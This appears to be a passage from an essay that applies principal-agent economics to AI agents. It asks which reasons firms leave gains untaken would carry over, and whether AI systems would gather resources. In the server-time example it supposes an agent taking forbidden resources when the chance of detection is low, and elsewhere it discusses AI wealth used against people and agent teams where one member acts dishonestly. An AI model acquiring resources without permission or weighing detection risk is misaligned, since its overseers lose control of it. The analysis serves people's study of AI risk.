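Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario requires only ordinary rents. In that scenario, the main harm comes later, when AI systems use their accumulated wealth to compete with people or fight them. Research on agency problems can help estimate how much the systems collect, but not what they would do with it. If 10,000 agents each kept $200 a month, they would have $24 million after a year, even though few owners would pay for an audit to recover $200.

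Most of the models also assume that the owner knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an example in which an owner rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide emissions. The owner expects it to store the carbon and does not know about another chemical reaction that would kill everyone. Garrett said that economists pay little attention to such cases because the result is obvious, not because they have shown that it can't happen.

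Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the agent was better at reasoning than the owner, and they warn that the conclusions often depend on details of the model. Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* that agents behave tolerably only where someone can detect and punish abuse, which people can't count on being able to do with powerful AI systems.

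A contract usually leaves out many situations that might arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposes that research on such contracts can help explain why AI systems do things their designers did not want. The vending-machine instructions, for example, told models to maximize their balance but did not mention what they owed customers.

Agency research is therefore most informative about AI systems that people can still monitor and replace. It is poor evidence that a superintelligent agent would take only modest rents.

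### Which causes would carry over

Firms leave gains untaken for several reasons, and AI agents would share some of them more than others.

| Why firms leave gains untaken | A single AI agent | A team of AI agents | An agent trained to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal conflict | Mostly not | Yes, if members have different goals or information | Less, because it reports accurately |
| Unseen options | Yes, but less as it improves | Yes, if members have the same blind spots | Yes |
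| Costly attention | Yes, but usually at a lower cost | Yes, with an added cost of coordination | Yes |
| Flat payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak selection | Yes, unless it has many rivals and short generations | Yes, unless someone keeps replacing the worst members | Yes, and it may survive only if people reward honesty |
| Law and conscience | Only if it has learned such limits or expects punishment | Only as far as its least scrupulous member | Yes, when the gain requires deception |

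The soccer-ball makers missed a tenth of their profit because the cutters would have lost pay by using the new die. A single AI agent has no separate workers with competing interests, but a team of agents might. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that such teams have agency problems because their members have different information and may have their own goals. Even identical copies could come into conflict if their owner scored each one separately. Honesty would make a team better at finding small gains, since an honest cutter would have told the owner how many extra pieces the new die produced.

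Agents can also miss an option because nothing leads them to look for it, and honesty gives them no particular advantage in finding it. Grace describes a system that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as which way to move when it is in the hallway. It could do the job well without searching for a better way. A team can search more widely, but copies of the same model may all overlook the same option.

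Attention may be the cost that AI changes most. In one of Grace's examples, people who are good at mental arithmetic probably buy cheaper groceries, but they do not make much better choices about large sums, because anyone will get out a calculator for those. If that is right, an agent that calculates almost for free will differ from people mainly in its small decisions. Testing the battery price took $75 worth of the shop owner's time. At 16 cents a message, an AI could send 20 messages about it for $3.20, so a gain of $40 a year would be worth pursuing.

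Attention would still take computing that an agent could use for something more valuable. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents that had to pay for their output gradually wrote less and did worse work. A team also uses computing to share what its members have found.

Some choices have flat payoffs no matter who makes them. If a price is already within 1% of the best one, even an agent that calculates perfectly can gain very little by correcting it. Grace makes a similar point about forks, which are already so good that even a much better designer could hardly improve them. An AI could get closer to the best price than a firm would, but like a firm, it would need enough sales to measure the difference. Gains from extra resources, however, are usually first-order, meaning that a small increase in resources brings a roughly proportional gain.

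Weak selection lets wasteful agents survive. A single AI with no rivals would face no selection, so it could stay wasteful for as long as its resources lasted. An owner who kept replacing the worst members of a team would create selection within the team, and honest members would survive only if the owner's test did not penalize honesty.

Executives can go to prison, and many would refuse to do certain things even without that threat. Arbital's example is that even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. An AI has no such personal stake unless training gives it one, though it may care about being shut down. A team is harder to restrain than a single agent if one willing member is enough to carry out a dishonest act. If each of 100 agents independently refuses 99% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one agrees.

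An agent trained to be honest should turn down any gain that requires lying, large or small, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it refused to invent a date of birth. But honesty alone would not stop an agent from openly collecting resources.

### Two thousand dollars of server time

Suppose a delivery company earns $20 million a year and uses an AI agent to plan its routes. The company could get $2,000 worth of free server time from a supplier by checking old invoices and filing claims. The work would take an employee 40 hours and cost $2,400 in wages, so the company ignores the offer. The agent could do the same work with $30 of computing.

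If the agent's goal is the company's profit, it should file the claims, because they would raise profit by $1,970, or about 0.01%. The gain is first-order, and the agent can read the amount on the invoices. None of the company's reasons for ignoring the offer apply to the agent, except that it might never look at the invoices.

A team of agents could still miss the gain if their owner scores each only on its own task. If one agent handles invoices and another plans routes, the first has no use for the server time and the second doesn't know about it.

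The case changes if the agent needs permission and doesn't have it. Suppose the extra server time would help it achieve 0.01% more of its goal, but its owner would shut it down on finding out, and it would then achieve nothing. If p is the chance of being found out, taking the server time is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 1.0001 > 1,

so p has to be below about one in 10,000. The smaller the gain, the smaller the risk that should deter the agent. Even fairly poor monitoring could therefore prevent an agent from taking small gains that its owner forbids, provided the agent has a lot to lose. It would not deter an agent that was sure of escaping detection, or one that expected its owner to shut it down anyway.

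An honest agent could ask the owner, who would probably agree. The company would then get $2,000 of server time that it had been ignoring.

### Profit and other goals

For a firm, money is the goal as well as a resource. An extra $1,970 is worth having whatever else the firm does and however much profit it has already made. The claim about AI concerns agents with many different goals, and for most of those agents, money or server time is useful only as a means.

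If the routing agent only wants to finish today's routes on time, the claims are a distraction because the server time would arrive too late. If it wants the shortest possible routes over the next ten years, the extra server time might help a little. Grace similarly argues that a player who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

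Firms are therefore an unusually favorable case for the claim that agents gather resources. If trading firms race for £1.85, that is good evidence about agents that want as much money as possible, but much weaker evidence about an agent that wants to win one game. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry draws a related distinction between natural selection, which he considers a proven way to produce selfish creatures, and instrumental convergence, which he thinks depends on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

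Whether an AI agent would miss the same kinds of gains as a firm depends on why the firm misses them. An agent that searched as badly as a firm would miss similar opportunities whatever its goal. But a firm might also turn down a cheaper supplier out of loyalty to its current one, and an agent would do the same only if it had a similar concern.

Grace also has goals, such as finding a good romance, and agrees that controlling the universe would help with them if it took no effort or resources. But it would be extremely difficult and take vast resources, so it isn't worth considering for nearly every human goal. AI systems might find it easier, and Grace asks whether it would be easier by enough to turn a hopeless plan into the best one.
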